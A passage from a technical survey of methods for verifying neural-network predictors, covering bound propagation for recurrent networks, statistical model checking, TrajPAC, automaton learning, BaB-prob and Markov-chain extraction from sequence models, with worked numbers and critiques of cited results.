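The limit is lower but still too high to prove the claim. The remaining slack comes from the kink in max(0, v) at zero, so the verifier splits the problem there. If v is at least zero, h₂ equals x₂ − h₁ and y equals x₂, which is at most 1. If v is at most zero, h₂ is zero and y equals h₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1, which proves the claim.

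Other verifiers describe the set of possible values as a star set, which consists of all points

c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m

whose coefficients α satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A layer that only multiplies by weights and adds constants turns one star set into another without any loss. At nonlinear functions the verifier again has to split the set or enlarge it. If it only ever enlarges the set, the method is sound but incomplete, which means that its proofs are correct but it can fail to prove a true claim.

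### Long histories and multiplied gates

Every split doubles the number of cases. A network with 64 hidden values and 32 observations has 2,048 places where a split might be necessary, and splitting at all of them would produce 2²⁰⁴⁸ cases. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, therefore split at only a few hidden values, chosen by estimated influence on the output. They process early steps first because slack from the first step passes through all the later ones.

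A classifier that reads two observations illustrates the benefit of splitting. Before any split, the correct class is guaranteed to score at least 0.18, but another class could reach 0.21, so the proof fails. Splitting on one hidden value in the first step creates two cases. In one, the correct class scores at least 0.23 and the other class at most 0.19. In the second, these limits are 0.27 and 0.17, so the correct class wins in both cases.

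Lin and Hong increased the noise for each of 50 images until linear bounds alone failed, then tested whether splitting could still complete the proof. For networks with 64 hidden values and the smooth activation function tanh, splitting completed it for 30 images when the network read each image in 8 steps, but for only 4 when it read the image in 32. Slack builds up over more steps in the longer case, so a limited number of splits removes a smaller share of it.

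LSTMs add another difficulty because their gates multiply quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose a gate lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the content c that it multiplies lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Writing the gate as 0.5 + g, with g between −0.1 and 0.1, gives

(0.5 + g) · c = 0.5c + g · c

The last term lies between −0.05 and 0.05, so the product lies between the planes 0.5c − 0.05 and 0.5c + 0.05. If the noise doubles the range of both factors, the uncertainty grows fourfold, to ±0.2. Each LSTM step has three such products per hidden value. A network the size of Kurtz and Lin's has 20 hidden values, so a history of ten observations involves 600 products.

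*POPQORN* (2019) introduced bounding planes for these products. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) fitted the planes by optimisation at sampled points. A plane that lies below the surface at every sampled point may still cut through it elsewhere, so the method then shifts the plane until it is a true bound. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) chose the upper and lower planes together to keep the volume and surface area between them small.

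They tested this on LSTMs that classify handwritten digits, with noise of up to 0.012 on each input value. With 32 hidden values and images cut into four pieces, their method proved 83% of cases, against 45% for the 2020 method. With seven pieces, it proved 53%, against 14%. Stacking three LSTM layers instead of one reduced the new method's share from 83% to 59%. With two layers and noise of 0.020, Lin and colleagues proved 18% of cases when they divided the range of each product into two parts and 64% when they used 16, which took about 2.7 times as long. Lin and Hong also applied their splitting to LSTMs. With 32 hidden values, it completed 14 of the 16 proofs that had failed at one step, but only 8 of the 50 that had failed at seven steps.

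A much cheaper proof is possible if the network forgets. Liu, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Analysis of Classification Using Recurrent Neural Networks with Perturbed Sequential Input*, assume that two different hidden states always move closer together when they receive the same observation, by at least a factor λ below 1. If noise of size d in one observation shifts the hidden state by at most κd, the total shift after t steps is at most

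κd (1 + λ + … + λᵗ⁻¹) ≤ κd / (1 − λ)

With λ = 0.8 this is 5κd, however long the history is. If λ were 1.1, the bound would be 16κd after ten steps and 164κd after 30. But a network with λ = 0.8 also loses real information, so after 50 steps at most about a hundred-thousandth of an early difference remains. The assumption therefore conflicts with the main reason for using an LSTM, which is to retain information about events from far back.

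### Proofs for time series with sensor noise

Most of these experiments concern classifiers, where the property to verify is only that noise leaves the order of the scores unchanged. Pal and colleagues verified networks that estimate a number from a time series, which is closer to forecasting a position. Both networks are convolutional, so they contain no LSTM gates. One estimates a battery's charge from five measured quantities over 30 time steps, and its estimate must stay within 5% of the actual charge. The other estimates the remaining life of a jet engine from 17 quantities over 30 steps, with a tolerance of ±10.

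For each of 100 successive time steps, they computed a star set containing every possible output and checked whether the set lay inside the tolerance. The table shows the share of steps in the battery experiment that passed this check.

| Noise on the battery data | 1% noise | 2.5% noise | 5% noise | Average time at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quantity, last step only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.7 s |
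| One quantity, all steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 21 s |
| All quantities, last step only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.9 s |
| All quantities, all steps | 100% | 0% | 0% | 92 s |

The network may fail at fewer than 100 steps despite the zeros, because the method enlarges the sets and may include outputs that no noise can produce. Noise on the last step alone gives the same results as noise on all steps, and Pal and colleagues suggest that the last step influences the output most. If the earlier steps hardly affect it, this experiment is only weak evidence about predictors that depend on a long history.

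They also introduced a softer measure, the share of the calculated output range that lies inside the tolerance. When all the battery measurements are noisy, it is 74% at 2.5% noise and 36% at 5%. These percentages are not success probabilities, because the measure ignores how often outputs fall in each part of the range. If the range is five units long and three of them are acceptable, the measure is 60%, whether nearly all noisy inputs or none of them lead to outputs in the other two units.

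With noise on one quantity at only the last of the 30 input steps, the engine network passed at just 13 of the 100 steps tested, at all three noise levels. Noise is therefore unlikely to be the main problem, and Pal and colleagues acknowledge that the network follows the actual remaining life poorly. With noise on one quantity at all 30 input steps, the result fell from 13 to 8 as the noise increased, and the average time rose from 33 to 108 seconds. Pal and colleagues left out noise on all 17 quantities at all 30 input steps, a 510-dimensional box, because the computation took too long.

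### The reach of verifiers in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition in which the organisers run verifiers on the same problems and comparable hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 teams, 13 tools and 3,618 problems. Several tools support recurrent networks, including the winner, α,β-CROWN. But the organisers' overview of the network types in 25 sets of problems includes no recurrent network, so the competition does not show how well the tools handle LSTMs.

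The competition's nearest equivalent to a motion predictor is a group of three convolutional networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components from time series. They have between 400 and 800 inputs, but the robustness problems add noise to only 2 to 16 of them, at a size of up to 40%.

Many recent trajectory predictors use transformers, which process the whole history at once and weight its parts by "attention". Attention also multiplies quantities that depend on the input, so it causes the same difficulty as LSTM gates. The 2026 competition included problems on two image transformers, with two and three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters each, far fewer than a transformer of ordinary size. The developers of these problems had simplified the networks for verification and allowed noise of only 1/255 per pixel value, a single brightness level. They also removed the problems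 that a simple method could solve.

Verifiers can also run out of time on networks trained to make proofs easier. Ladner and colleagues report a test of α,β-CROWN on six such image classifiers with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The verifier left 2,994 of the 60,000 problems undecided, including 14% of the problems for one network.

### Failures in a corner of the box

Suppose a predictor has 20 inputs, each with an error that the sampler draws uniformly and independently from −0.1 to 0.1 metres. The forecast fails only if all 20 errors lie in the top tenth of this range, between 0.08 and 0.1. The failing share of the box is then

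(1/10)²⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

A computer doing a billion runs per second would take about 3,200 years on average to find one violation. Three million clean runs would correctly support an upper limit of one in a million on p, but the predictor would still have a failure that exhaustive verification of the box would find.

An attacker who knows the weights may find the failing corner in a moment. The attacker can calculate whether raising or lowering each coordinate increases the forecast error, then push all 20 as far as possible in the harmful direction. This leads directly to the corner if the network is roughly linear within the box. Pham and colleagues' optimisation engine similarly found counterexamples for hundreds of properties that their random test had accepted. However, a failed search does not prove that no counterexample exists. One problem set in the 2026 competition tests whether verifiers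 wrongly report a proof, using networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find.

If the errors are uniform and independent, a failure with probability 10⁻²⁰ has no practical importance. At 7,200 forecasts per hour, it would occur about once in 1.6 trillion years. But the corner matters if someone manipulates the sensor, or if a shared bias pushes all the errors in the same direction. A proof over the box makes no assumption about how the errors depend on each other, so it covers both cases as long as each error stays within its limit.

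### What a proof leaves open

If one input in the box fails, no proof exists, and the verifier can at best return a counterexample. It gives the same result for a predictor that fails on 10⁻²⁰ of the box as for one that fails on half of it. The user can repeat the proof with smaller boxes and report the largest for which it succeeds. *FANNet*, by Naseer, Minhas and colleagues, similarly used model checking to determine that a small leukaemia classifier tolerates noise of ±11%. Such a tolerance is useful for choosing a sensor, but it doesn't show how often larger noise would cause an error.

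A proof also applies only to the weights that the verifier analysed. Kurtz and Lin's network keeps training during the flight, so each round of training would require a new proof. The network makes two forecasts per second, while Pal and colleagues' verification took between 0.7 and 108 seconds on average, depending on the noise, for networks without recurrence. Dropout adds to the problem because each random choice of zeroed entries produces a different network. Some verifiers, including the latest version of NNV, the tool that Pal and colleagues extended, can treat the weights as uncertain within limits, but those limits would have to include all the weights the network might learn.

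Finally, the input set must have limits. A box around one recorded history covers noise in that history but not the next obstacle's history. A box large enough for all histories is feasible when the network has few inputs. For example, one group of problems in the 2026 competition requires proofs over the full range of a controller's two to six state variables. With 20 position coordinates, such a box would also contain motions that no obstacle can perform, and a counterexample among them would matter little.

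### From a proof to a probability

Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so no bounded box contains all of it. But a proof over a bounded box still limits the violation probability, because violations can then occur only outside it. Suppose the 20 inputs of one history have independent Gaussian errors, and a verifier has proved that no violation occurs as long as each error is within four standard deviations. A single error exceeds this limit with probability 6.33 × 10⁻⁵. At least one of the 20 does so with probability

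1 − (1 − 6.33 × 10⁻⁵)²⁰ = 0.13%

Even if every input outside the box led to a violation, p for this history would be at most 0.13%. This limit has no confidence level because the calculation involves no sampling. To extend it to all histories in D, the user needs a proof around each one.

The next table shows the same calculation for other boxes and the number of clean runs that would support the same limit at 95% confidence.

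| Half-width of the box | Limit on p | Clean runs for the same limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 5.3% | 56 |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.13% | 2,365 |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.0011% | about 261,000 |
| 6 standard deviations | 0.000004% | about 76 million |

Widening the box from four to six standard deviations lowers the limit by a factor of about 32,000, and sampling would need about 32,000 times as many clean runs to establish the lower limit. The 0.13% limit for four standard deviations holds even if the errors are dependent, because the union bound gives the same figure (20 × 6.33 × 10⁻⁵). Both limits assume that the real noise has tails no thicker than a Gaussian's, so a sensor that occasionally jumps by several metres would invalidate them.

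For many predictors, however, no such proof exists. For the predictor that averages ten displacements, the forecast error is the sum of ten Gaussian errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The four-standard-deviation box includes the case where all ten errors are 0.4 metres and the forecast is wrong by four metres. With a tolerance of one metre, the proof succeeds only for boxes of up to one standard deviation. The probability that at least one of the ten errors lies outside a one-standard-deviation box is 97.8%, so this is the upper bound on p, although the true value is 0.16%.

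A better-shaped set reduces the gap. A ball that limits the sum of the squared errors can be larger without containing a violation, which lowers the upper bound on p to 44%. A set that restricts only the sum of the errors gives exactly 0.16%, but choosing it requires already knowing that the forecast error depends on that sum alone. For an LSTM, the user must also find a suitable set.

### The two methods side by side

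| | Statistical model checking | Exhaustive verification |
|---|---|---|
| What the user assumes | A distribution for histories, futures and noise, and independent runs | A bounded set that contains all relevant inputs, and a verifier without errors |
| What a positive result guarantees | A limit on p with a stated confidence | No violation in the set, under any distribution |
| Cost | About 3 divided by the limit on p, in clean runs at 95% confidence | Grows with network size, history length and noise, and may end without a verdict |
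| Access needed | Permission to run the predictor, and a source of inputs | The weights and structure, in a form that the verifier supports |
| What a failure report contains | The number of violations and the runs in which they occurred | One failing input, without its probability |

The failing runs that a sampler finds are typical of the failures that occur under D. If most of them contain a sharp turn, the developer knows to add more sharp turns to the training data. A verifier's counterexample may be an input that would almost never occur, so the user should check whether its noise pattern is plausible for the sensor before retraining the network.

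The user should also run the counterexample through the flight software. Many verifiers use exact arithmetic, while a computer rounds after each operation, so an input close to the limit can fail in the verifier's calculation and pass in practice, or the reverse. Ladner and colleagues report that the organisers of the 2026 competition ran every reported counterexample in one fixed software environment and gave full credit if the output missed the required range by no more than 0.0001. But they counted another tool's proof as refuted only if the counterexample met the conditions exactly.

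## Methods that combine sampling with a model or a proof

A plain random run gives a single yes or no, and an exhaustive verifier works only on a network it can bound. Some methods combine parts of both approaches, either by building a simpler model of the network and analysing that model completely, or by adding a probability distribution to a verifier's bounds. They differ in the information they require about the predictor and in how much of the result they prove.

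### Fitting a linear model to the forecast error

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *TRAJPAC*, check predictors of pedestrian motion on one recorded scene at a time. The input box contains every version of the scene in which each coordinate of the pedestrian's history, and of the neighbours' histories, lies within a distance r of its recorded value. They define two properties for this box:

- **Label robustness:** for every history in the box, every forecast that the predictor can return has an average displacement error of at most s.
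- **Pure robustness:** for every history in the box, every forecast lies within an average distance s of some forecast for the undisturbed history.

Label robustness limits the forecast's error, while pure robustness limits how much the noise changes the forecast. The definition of pure robustness refers to "some forecast" because these predictors use random numbers and return different forecasts for the same history.

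An exhaustive proof of either property is out of reach for such large networks. TrajPAC therefore proceeds as follows:

1. Draw K noisy histories uniformly from the box, run the predictor on each, and record the average distance from the true future or from an undisturbed forecast.
2. Find the linear function of the coordinates whose largest deviation from the K recorded distances is as small as possible. Call this deviation λ.
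3. Add λ to the function's maximum over the box. If the sum is at most s, answer "yes".
4. Otherwise, look for a counterexample among the samples and at the corner of the box where the linear function is largest. Answer "no" if there is one and "unknown" if there is none.

Suppose r is 0.03 metres and the fitted function is 0.60 + 4e₁ − 2e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the errors in the two coordinates of the last position. Its maximum over the box is 0.60 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.78 metres. Adding λ = 0.12 gives a bound of 0.90 metres, so the answer is "yes" for a limit of one metre.

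The guarantee is of the PAC type. With confidence 1 − η, at most a fraction ε of new samples deviate from the linear function by more than λ, provided that

K ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/η) + 2T(N + 1) + 1)

where T is the number of observed steps and N the number of neighbours. A ranking argument like the one for conformal prediction explains why the number of coordinates matters. With eight observed positions and no neighbours, the fit has 18 unknowns: 16 slopes, an intercept and λ. At most 18 samples determine the best fit, and removing any other sample leaves it unchanged. A new sample can fall outside the band only if it is one of the 18 or fewer that determine the fit to all K + 1 samples, and by symmetry this has an average probability of at most 18/(K + 1).

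For ε = η = 0.01, the formula gives 4,322 runs without neighbours and 20,322 with five neighbours. It omits λ from the count of unknowns, and including λ adds 200 runs in each case.

A user who only wants to show that p is at most 1% with 99% confidence can use the zero-violation rule, which needs 459 runs with no violations. TrajPAC needs more runs, but it also provides a bound in metres, a likely worst corner, and a slope for every coordinate. The slopes were generally largest for the most recent positions, and the pedestrian's own path often mattered most. In one street scene, MemoNet's predictions were strongly affected by two people walking towards the pedestrian, while Trajectron++'s were affected by two who were walking away.

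### Four pedestrian predictors

Zhang and colleagues tested four predictors on 15 recorded cases from five scenes. Each predictor received 3.2 seconds of motion and forecast the next 4.8 seconds. The noise limit r was 0.03 metres, and the error limit s was 1 metre for label robustness and 0.5 metres for pure robustness.

| Predictor | Average error without noise | Cases with a label counterexample | Cases with a pure counterexample | Samples per second |
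|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.43 m | 4 | 1 | 52 |
| MemoNet | 0.40 m | 2 | 0 | 0.9 to 1.9 |
| AgentFormer | 0.39 m | 13 | 3 | 12 to 16 |
| MID | 0.30 m | 8 | 1 | 0.13 to 0.14 |

Accuracy without noise did not predict label robustness well. AgentFormer was about as accurate as MemoNet but had counterexamples in 13 cases, compared with 2 for MemoNet. MID had the lowest average error but had counterexamples in more than half of the cases.

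Some of these counterexamples may come from the predictors' own randomness rather than from noise, because thousands of repeated forecasts for the undisturbed history could also include one that exceeds the limit. AgentFormer had few counterexamples to pure robustness, which suggests that small noise seldom moved its forecasts far. To separate the two causes, the user can draw the same number of forecasts without noise and count how many exceed the limit.

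The error measure is also lenient, because it is a best-of-N score that counts only the best of 20 forecasts. A "yes" therefore means that the best forecast's average error over the horizon was usually within a metre. Its error at the last step may still be much more than a metre.

To reduce the number of unknowns, Zhang and colleagues first estimate all the linear model's slopes by ordinary regression, then refit only the largest on new samples. Poor estimates of the remaining slopes make λ larger but do not invalidate the guarantee, which depends only on the refit. For Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, they used 30,000 samples for the first fit and 12,000 for the refit. For MID, they used only 4,000 and 3,000, because generating 10,000 samples takes about 20 hours. At ε = η = 0.01, 12,000 samples allow up to 54 refitted slopes, while 3,000 allow up to nine, fewer than the 16 coordinates of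 a single pedestrian's history. With fewer samples, they also had fewer chances to find a counterexample, so MID's eight cases are not directly comparable with the other results.

At the rates in the table, sampling for one case takes about 13 minutes for Trajectron++ and 14 to 15 hours for MID, even with the reduced number of samples. Fitting the model takes about another second. Zhang and colleagues call the method highly efficient based on the fitting time alone, without counting the sampling.

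The bound can be much higher than any observed error. For label robustness, it exceeded the largest sampled error by an average of 0.20 to 0.38 metres, depending on the predictor. In one case, no sampled error of Trajectron++ was above 0.86 metres, but the bound was 1.01 metres, so the answer was "unknown". The zero-violation rule, applied to the 12,000 samples from the second phase alone, gives 99% confidence that p is at most 0.04% in this case.

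Zhang and colleagues regard a "yes" as far stronger than the result of a hypothesis test, because the linear model supports it. But the linear model may be wrong on up to 1% of the box, which can include the corner with the largest error. As a check, they ran a standard gradient-based attack on Trajectron++ and AgentFormer. The attack found no counterexample wherever the answer was "yes" or "unknown", and it missed some of the counterexamples that TrajPAC had found. These results are encouraging but do not prove that the "yes" answers are correct. Each guarantee covers only one recorded scene, so 15 cases cannot show how a predictor behaves in most other scenes.

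### Learning an automaton from a recurrent network

A linear model suits small changes to numerical inputs. A finite automaton is a more natural model for a recurrent network that reads symbols and answers yes or no. An automaton has finitely many states, moves to a new state after each symbol, and accepts or rejects the sequence according to its last state.

Suppose a drone uses a network to predict whether it can safely pass an obstacle. The network's input is the sequence of the obstacle's moves, each of which is "towards" the drone, "away" from it or "sideways". The user requires that the network never output "safe" when the last three moves were all "towards". A violation is then a sequence that ends in three "towards" moves but that the network labels "safe".

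*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) combines learning an automaton with checking the property:

1. A learning algorithm queries the network on selected sequences and builds an automaton that agrees with the answers.
2. A model checker searches the automaton for a sequence that it accepts and the rule forbids.
3. If there is such a sequence, the network reads it too. If the network also accepts it, the sequence is a real counterexample. If not, the learning algorithm uses it to correct the automaton.
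4. If there is no such sequence, the sampler draws random sequences and looks for one that the network accepts but the automaton rejects. Any such sequence is either a violation or another correction. If the sample contains none, the procedure reports that the property holds.

The guarantee comes from the fourth step. At that point the automaton accepts no forbidden sequence, so every violation by the network is also a disagreement with the automaton. If the two disagree with probability at most ε, the violation probability p is also at most ε. The automaton doesn't have to copy the network exactly, because disagreements on permitted sequences don't invalidate this bound.

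The procedure tests a new automaton after every correction, so it must divide the allowed failure probability among the tests. If each test gets half the share of the previous one, it needs only about 0.7/ε more runs than that test.

The alternative is to draw random sequences and check each one directly for a violation. This is simpler but can take a long time when violations require a particular pattern. If the network fails only after eight moves towards the drone, a random sequence of eight moves has a 1 in 6,561 chance of containing the failure. A model checker can find the failure at once if the automaton represents it.

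*Property-Directed Verification* reports that its method finds short counterexamples quickly. A loop in the automaton can turn one counterexample into many. If the automaton is in the same state before and after the moves "away, sideways", the user can repeat this pair any number of times and run each longer sequence through the network. If the network accepts them all, the fault probably lies in how it processes the repeated part, which a single random counterexample would not show. The method can also certify robustness by checking the rule that small changes to a sequence must not change its label.

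### A mistake in the run count

For pure sampling, *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* prints the number of runs as

log(2/ε) / (2γ²)

where ε is the allowed violation probability and γ is the allowed probability of a wrong "property holds". In Hoeffding's bound, the two parameters are the other way round:

log(2/γ) / (2ε²)

The table compares both formulas with the zero-violation rule for ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.05. The last column shows how often a network with a violation probability of exactly 0.001 would pass.

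| Formula | Runs | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | 1,521 | 22% |
| Zero-violation rule | 2,995 | 5% |
| Hoeffding's bound | 1,844,440 | practically zero |

A test that uses the printed formula therefore accepts such a network more than four times as often as intended. With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.001, the same mistake raises the required number of runs to 1.8 million, when 135 clean runs would be enough.

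The mistake does not affect the number of runs in the experiments, because both parameters were 0.0005 there. But even the correct formula requires far more runs than necessary for a procedure that stops at the first violation, about 16.6 million compared with about 15,200 under the zero-violation rule. The automaton method uses a different formula that requires far fewer samples. So when a network has no violations that sampling can easily find, the comparison of running times favours the automaton method partly because of the formulas. The comparison is fairer when both methods find a counterexample early, because neither then needs its full sample.

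*Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022) is a later journal version of the work. Implementations of the sampling procedure from either version should use the zero-violation rule to calculate the run count.

The automaton method needs a finite list of symbols, so the user must first convert positions in metres into grid cells or types of move. A network that keeps a count or stores many details may need an automaton too large to learn in the available time. A positive result also depends on the distribution of random sequences in the fourth step. If the sampler draws mostly short sequences, a network that fails only on long ones can still pass.

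### Splitting a network into linear pieces

Unlike TrajPAC and the automaton method, *BaB-prob* uses the network's weights. It starts with a verifier's linear bounds and a distribution for the input noise, and determines whether the output is positive with at least a required probability. A positive output can mean that the correct class has the higher score.

The method does not divide the range of the inputs. It splits on the sign of the value that enters a ReLU unit, the function max(0, v), because the function is linear for either sign. Suppose an input x is uniform between −1 and 1, the network computes

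f(x) = 0.8 − max(0, x)

and f must be positive with a probability of at least 85%. On this range, max(0, x) lies between 0 and (x + 1)/2. The output is therefore at least 0.3 − x/2, which is positive for x below 0.6, and at most 0.8, which is always positive. The required probability is thus between 80% and 100%, and the question stays open.

Splitting the inputs at x = 0 gives the exact probability. For the negative half, the output is always 0.8, which is positive, so this half contributes 50%. For the other half, the output is 0.8 − x, which is positive until x reaches 0.8, so it contributes 40%. The total is 90%, so the network meets the requirement.

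In a larger network, the algorithm keeps a list of branches, each with a lower and an upper bound on its contribution. It repeatedly splits the branch with the widest gap between its bounds and stops when the sum of the lower bounds reaches the requirement or the sum of the upper bounds falls below it. A network has finitely many ReLU units, and once a branch has none left to split, its bounds are equal. The algorithm therefore always ends with the correct answer, although the number of branches can double with each additional unit.

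This proof assumes exact branch probabilities. After several splits, a branch's contribution is the probability that a random input satisfies several linear inequalities at once. For Gaussian noise in hundreds of dimensions, calculating this takes too long, so the experiments estimate each probability from 100,000 random inputs. The final answer then has a confidence of at least

1 − exp(−N d² / (2V + 2d/3))

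where N = 100,000, d is the distance between the estimated bound and the required probability, and V is the sum of p_b(1 − p_b) over all branches b, with p_b for the branch's bound. Suppose a single branch remains and the requirement is 95%. An estimate of 96% leaves practically no doubt, but an estimate of 95.1% gives a confidence of only about 66%.

Even this formula does not give a strict guarantee in practice. V depends on the true probabilities, and the experiments use estimates instead. When the confidence is below 99.99%, the algorithm continues and checks again, which creates the same problem as stopping when an interval looks narrow enough. If time runs out with a lower confidence, the result still counts as a success. But over 99.5% of the successful results had a confidence above 99.99% by the formula. At that level, the union bound limits the error probability to 1% even after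 a hundred checks, apart from the inaccuracy in V.

A more basic objection to estimating the branch probabilities by simulation is that the user could estimate the overall probability directly. Running the network on 100,000 noisy inputs would give a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval with a margin of about 0.14 percentage points when the probability is near 95%. *BaB-prob* itself uses a sampling tool's results as the correct answers when testing the method on small networks. Splitting therefore adds little to the guarantee unless the branch probabilities are exact. With exact values, it could establish very small violation probabilities, which 100,000 samples cannot do.

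*BaB-prob* compares two rules for choosing the next split on image classifiers, with a required probability of 95% and a time limit of two minutes. For digit classifiers with 1,024 units per layer, the better rule led to a decision in all 30 cases with two hidden layers but in 57% with ten. For the most difficult convolutional network, which classified colour photographs, it led to a decision in a third of the cases.

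The experiments also included problems from VNN-COMP 2025. On the networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components from time series, *BaB-prob* with the better rule settled 97% of cases, and PV, a verifier that divides the input range instead of splitting at ReLU units, settled 94%. But on the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs, PV settled 92% and *BaB-prob* at most 48%. Dividing the input range works well with few inputs, but splitting at ReLU units tends to be better with many.

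The proof that the algorithm always reaches an answer covers feedforward networks with ReLU units and extends to other piecewise linear functions. In principle it also applies to recurrent ReLU networks, because the verifier unrolls them into feedforward networks. It does not apply to an LSTM, because an LSTM multiplies the outputs of smooth gate functions by other values, and no finite number of splits makes these products linear.

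### Extracting a Markov chain from a sequence model

Some sequence models output the probability of every possible next token, so the user can calculate with these probabilities instead of sampling from them. Spieker and colleagues do this for a GPT-2 model of manufacturing plans trained by Stathatos and colleagues. For one input, they build a Markov chain in which each state is a partial output. They drop next tokens with a probability below 0.5% and cut off any path whose total probability falls below 0.01% or whose length exceeds 20 tokens.

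Let F be the total probability of the forbidden outputs in the chain, and c the total probability that the extraction has cut off. All the forbidden outputs in the chain are real outputs of the model with their original probabilities, and at worst everything in c is forbidden too. The true probability therefore lies between

F and F + c

If the chain contains forbidden outputs with a total probability of 1% and the extraction has cut off 3%, the model produces a forbidden output with a probability between 1% and 4%. This interval is computed without random sampling, so it has no confidence level. Outputs that already break the grammar do not count towards c, because no continuation can make them complete.

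In the manufacturing study, a plan must begin with one operation that gives the part its shape. Operations that remove material may follow, and finishing operations come last. Spieker and colleagues checked eight versions of the model, trained on different shares of the data, and the table shows five of them. Its last column gives the share of parts for which the chain assigns at least 90% probability to plans in the correct order.

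| Training data | Correct test sequences | Average probability cut off | Parts with at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 86.3% | 0% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 15.5% | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 9.3% | 57.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 5.1% | 97.1% |
| 70% | 100% | 2.6% | 100% |

When the model was trained on at least 10% of the data, no chain contained a plan in the wrong order. As Spieker and colleagues point out, a result of zero does not certify the absence of violations. For the version trained on 70% of the data, the interval for the probability of a wrong order runs from zero to 2.6% on average.

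In the last column, with 10% of the training data, three quarters of the parts missed the 90% mark only because the extraction had cut off more than 10% of the probability. Their chains contained no plan in the wrong order. The rise from 25.2% to 97.1% therefore shows that the model's predictions became more concentrated, but not necessarily that it made fewer ordering mistakes.

Two refinements reduced the cut-off probability only slightly. Lowering the token threshold from 0.5% to 0.01% reduced it from 2.5% to 1.9% for the version trained on the most data, and even lower thresholds left about 1.9%. The model spreads this remainder over many continuations that are each very improbable. The second refinement returns to the cut-off branches with the most probability and extends them. Five rounds reduced the median cut-off probability from 2.7% to 2.1%.

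Plain sampling can match such an interval fairly easily. For a single part, 114 sampled plans without a violation give an upper limit of 2.6% at 95% confidence, and 299 give 1%. But when the model is this concentrated, its chain has only 18 states on average, so extracting the chain takes less computation than sampling more than a hundred plans and gives a limit that is certain.

Spieker and colleagues also use the chain to find the most probable violation. They give each step a length equal to the negative logarithm of its probability, so the most probable path to a forbidden output is the shortest, and a standard shortest-path algorithm can find it. In the version trained on 1% of the data, the most probable misordered plan for one part began with a grinding operation, which belongs at the end. That plan had a probability of 0.35%, and greedy decoding would never have produced it.

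Finally, the chain can predict how well a filter would work. If a sampled plan is in the correct order with probability P, at least one of ten independent plans is correct in this respect with probability

1 − (1 − P)¹⁰

A low sampling temperature makes probable tokens more probable. At a temperature of 0.5, this figure rounded to 100.00% for the version trained on 1% of the data, so a filter that checks the order would almost always find a plan with an acceptable order. But a plan must meet other requirements too, and ten plans included the reference plan for only 56% of parts, compared with 47% for a single plan from greedy decoding.

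### What the certificate covers

A second case study shows how much the interval depends on the model. Spieker and colleagues applied the same extraction to a network with 87 million parameters that writes molecules as text, using a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. They started from 200 short beginnings of a molecule and used a chemistry program to check whether each completed text described a valid molecule. The chains had 13,150 states on average, and each took about eight minutes to extract.

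For 90 of the beginnings, the chain contained at least one valid molecule. On average over these 90, complete texts made up 24.8% of the probability and valid molecules 8.4%. About two thirds of the probability of the complete texts belonged to invalid molecules, which a check of the text's structure alone would have missed. The other 75.2% of the probability never reached a complete text in the chain, so the average probability of a valid molecule could be anywhere from 8.4% to 83.6%. For the remaining 110 beginnings, Spieker and colleagues found no valid molecule in the chain, which represents only part of the output.

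"Certified" refers to the probability that the model assigns to an output, for one input and one decoding rule. Spieker and colleagues call temperatures up to 1.0 a certified safe range for the versions trained on 30% and 70% of the manufacturing data, because at least 97% of parts stayed above the 90% mark. They tested only temperatures of 0.5, 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 and 2.0, so the certificate does not cover the temperatures in between.

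The certificate does not cover the choice of inputs. The manufacturing model has only 7,840 possible parts, so a user could build a chain for each one. The 200 beginnings of molecules are not a random sample of what users would enter, and Spieker and colleagues do not draw conclusions about other inputs from them. A certificate also cannot correct a poor specification. For example, a plan in the right order may still need a machine the factory does not have.

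### Choosing a method

When the user can run a predictor but not inspect it, TrajPAC is useful for finding which past positions have the most influence and where in a small box the error is likely to be largest. It suits predictors that produce thousands of forecasts in a reasonable time. If the user only wants a limit on p, the zero-violation rule or a Clopper-Pearson interval needs fewer runs and avoids "unknown" answers caused by a poor linear fit.

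Learning an automaton makes sense for a recurrent network that reads a small set of symbols and gives a yes-or-no answer, especially if the user suspects a repeated pattern behind its failures. *BaB-prob* suits a feedforward ReLU network with known noise if the branch probabilities can be calculated exactly. If they have to be estimated, direct sampling is a simpler way to answer the same question.

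A Markov chain works best for a model that produces short outputs and puts most of its probability on a few of them. If c is larger than the highest acceptable probability of a forbidden output, the chain can prove that the model is unacceptable but not that it is acceptable. The user can check whether c is too large on a few inputs before extracting thousands of chains, and switch to sampling if it is.

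None of these methods fits Kurtz and Lin's obstacle predictor well. It predicts positions rather than symbols or token probabilities, and the proof behind *BaB-prob* does not apply to its LSTM gates. TrajPAC could analyse a frozen copy of the network, but the network keeps training during the flight, so TrajPAC's linear model would soon be out of date. Random runs that include the training remain the most direct way to check the predictor.
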